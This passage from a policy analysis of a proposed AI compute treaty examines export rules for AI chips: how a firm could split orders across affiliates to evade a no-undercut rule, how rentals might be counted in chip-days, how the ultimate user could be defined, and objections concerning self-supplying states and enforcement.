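Adding published methods to paragraph 2 would have a limited effect, because a new method can bring a model under the compute limit. If a method cuts the compute needed to train a model from 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 5 × 10²³, a laboratory that uses it no longer breaks the limit. The researcher who published it has helped the laboratory do lawfully what the treaty was meant to prevent. To close this gap, a treaty would have to lower the limit or restrict the research itself, and MIRI proposes both.

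MIRI cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as its precedent for restricting research. The act made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, including private individuals. MIRI acknowledges that courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Scher regards verifying compliance with a research ban as one of the plan's weak points.

**A sale to a state outside the treaty.** A company in a country that has not joined the treaty orders 5,000 H100s and says it will use them to answer customers' questions. The country's law lets the company train a model of any size, and no inspector can visit. If the company has announced a training run above the limit, the exporting state must refuse the sale. If it hasn't, the clause permits the sale after the checks in paragraph 4. This is uncomfortable because nobody could tell afterwards whether the company had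 told the truth.

Belfield and MIRI would both generally refuse this order because of where the buyer is, much as the Convention does with Schedule 2 chemicals. With computing power, though, an exporter could offer something between refusal and an unrestricted sale. Under MIRI's rules, companies in non-member countries could still rent chips in a member's monitored data centre, although MIRI would consider banning that too. Belfield mentions selling such countries chips with restricted connections, which are hard to join into a large cluster. A buyer that really wanted only to answer customers' questions would lose little by accepting either option.

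### A no-undercut rule for computing power

The clause sets out what each supplier state must not do, but one supplier may see a danger that another misses. Suppose supplier A refuses to sell a firm 10,000 H100s because it believes the firm is planning a prohibited run, and the firm turns to supplier B. Under the Australia Group's no-undercut policy, B would have to consult A only if the consignee was the same and the specifications were at least similar.

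The firm can avoid both conditions by splitting its order among three affiliates. One affiliate orders Nvidia's older A100s, 9,500 of which have about as much computing power as 3,000 H100s.

| Deal with supplier B | Equivalent in H100s | Running total | Why the old wording misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first affiliate buys 3,000 H100s | 3,000 | 3,000 | Different consignee |
| The second affiliate buys 9,500 A100s | 3,000 | 6,000 | Different consignee, and arguably different specifications |
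| The third affiliate rents 4,000 H100s | 4,000 | 10,000 | No export, so no consignee |

The firm now has all the computing power that A refused, and B never had to call A. Nobody needed to lie about the affiliates' names or addresses.

An adapted rule would apply to the ultimate user instead of the consignee, and would count that user's total computing power. After A's denial, B would consult A before any sale or rental that took the firm and its affiliates above a small total, regardless of the chips used or who signed the contracts. MIRI's figure of 16 H100s might serve as the threshold. The total has to be cumulative, because otherwise the firm could stay below the threshold on each purchase by placing a thousand orders for ten chips each. B could still go ahead after hearing A's reasons, as under the Australia Group's policy.

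Suppliers would need a common unit, and MIRI's draft and the American rules already use the same one, total processing performance. For rentals, the rule should also count chip-days, because time matters as well as the number of chips. A firm that rents 10,000 H100s for three days gets enough computing power for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Averaged over a year, that rental comes to only 82 chips, too few to draw an official's attention.

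They would also have to agree who the ultimate user is. A test based on majority ownership could miss a firm that holds 49 per cent of each affiliate and still directs them all. A better test might be who decides what the chips compute and who receives the finished model. The cloud company and the customer each know only part of this, so officials would depend on contracts, payment records and, occasionally, information from employees.

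The supplier governments would then have to compare what they know. Belfield thinks a useful register of chips could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It would record who holds each chip but not who rents it. To add up rentals, B's cloud companies would have to disclose their customers to officials, who would share some of the names with A, where rival cloud companies are based. Businesses would object, and their objection would have some merit. Governments could reduce the problem by exchanging only the names of users that one of them had already refused, but they would then miss a developer that had divided its orders from the start and was never refused.

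### Objections to the duty

A duty never to assist would freeze the chip trade if it imposed strict liability, meaning liability without fault, because no seller can guarantee what a customer will do over a chip's working life. The burden would be heavier for chip sellers than for solvent sellers, because chips last much longer. The illustrative clause avoids this problem by requiring knowledge. MIRI would instead have the treaty body approve every transfer, which protects a seller who has the approval. That offers more certainty, but one office would have to examine much of the world's chip trade.

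Critics on the other side could say that a knowledge test rewards suppliers who avoid asking questions. Paragraph 3 covers deliberate ignorance, but proving it requires showing what officials suspected, and the evidence is usually in their own files. The adapted no-undercut rule would help. Once A has sent B a denial that names the firm and gives reasons, B can no longer claim that it wasn't warned. The treaty could also treat a notice sent to one office as known to the whole government, a rule the Convention lacks. However, A would have to give its real reasons, which governments often keep secret.

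The third objection is more damaging. A state that makes its own chips needs no supplier, so a duty never to assist cannot limit what it trains. On its own, the clause would restrict what exporters could supply to countries that depend on them, but leave the United States, and in time perhaps China, free to train whatever they liked.

The reply is that a duty never to assist belongs only in a treaty that also limits training by the United States and China directly, with inspectors rather than exporters checking their compliance. MIRI's draft treaty works this way. It would require monitoring of chip factories as well as data centres, and would halt AI chip production wherever monitoring was not possible. The duty never to assist would then mainly concern countries that buy their chips from others.

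If a state makes its own chips and refuses to join, suppliers could stop servicing its factories and selling it new machines, which might slow it down for some years. MIRI also proposes sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on data centres, which the parties would agree in advance not to treat as aggression. The Australia Group does nothing like this. A government might readily promise not to sell chips for a prohibited run but still refuse to sign a treaty that authorised bombing the data centre, particularly if the target country had nuclear weapons.
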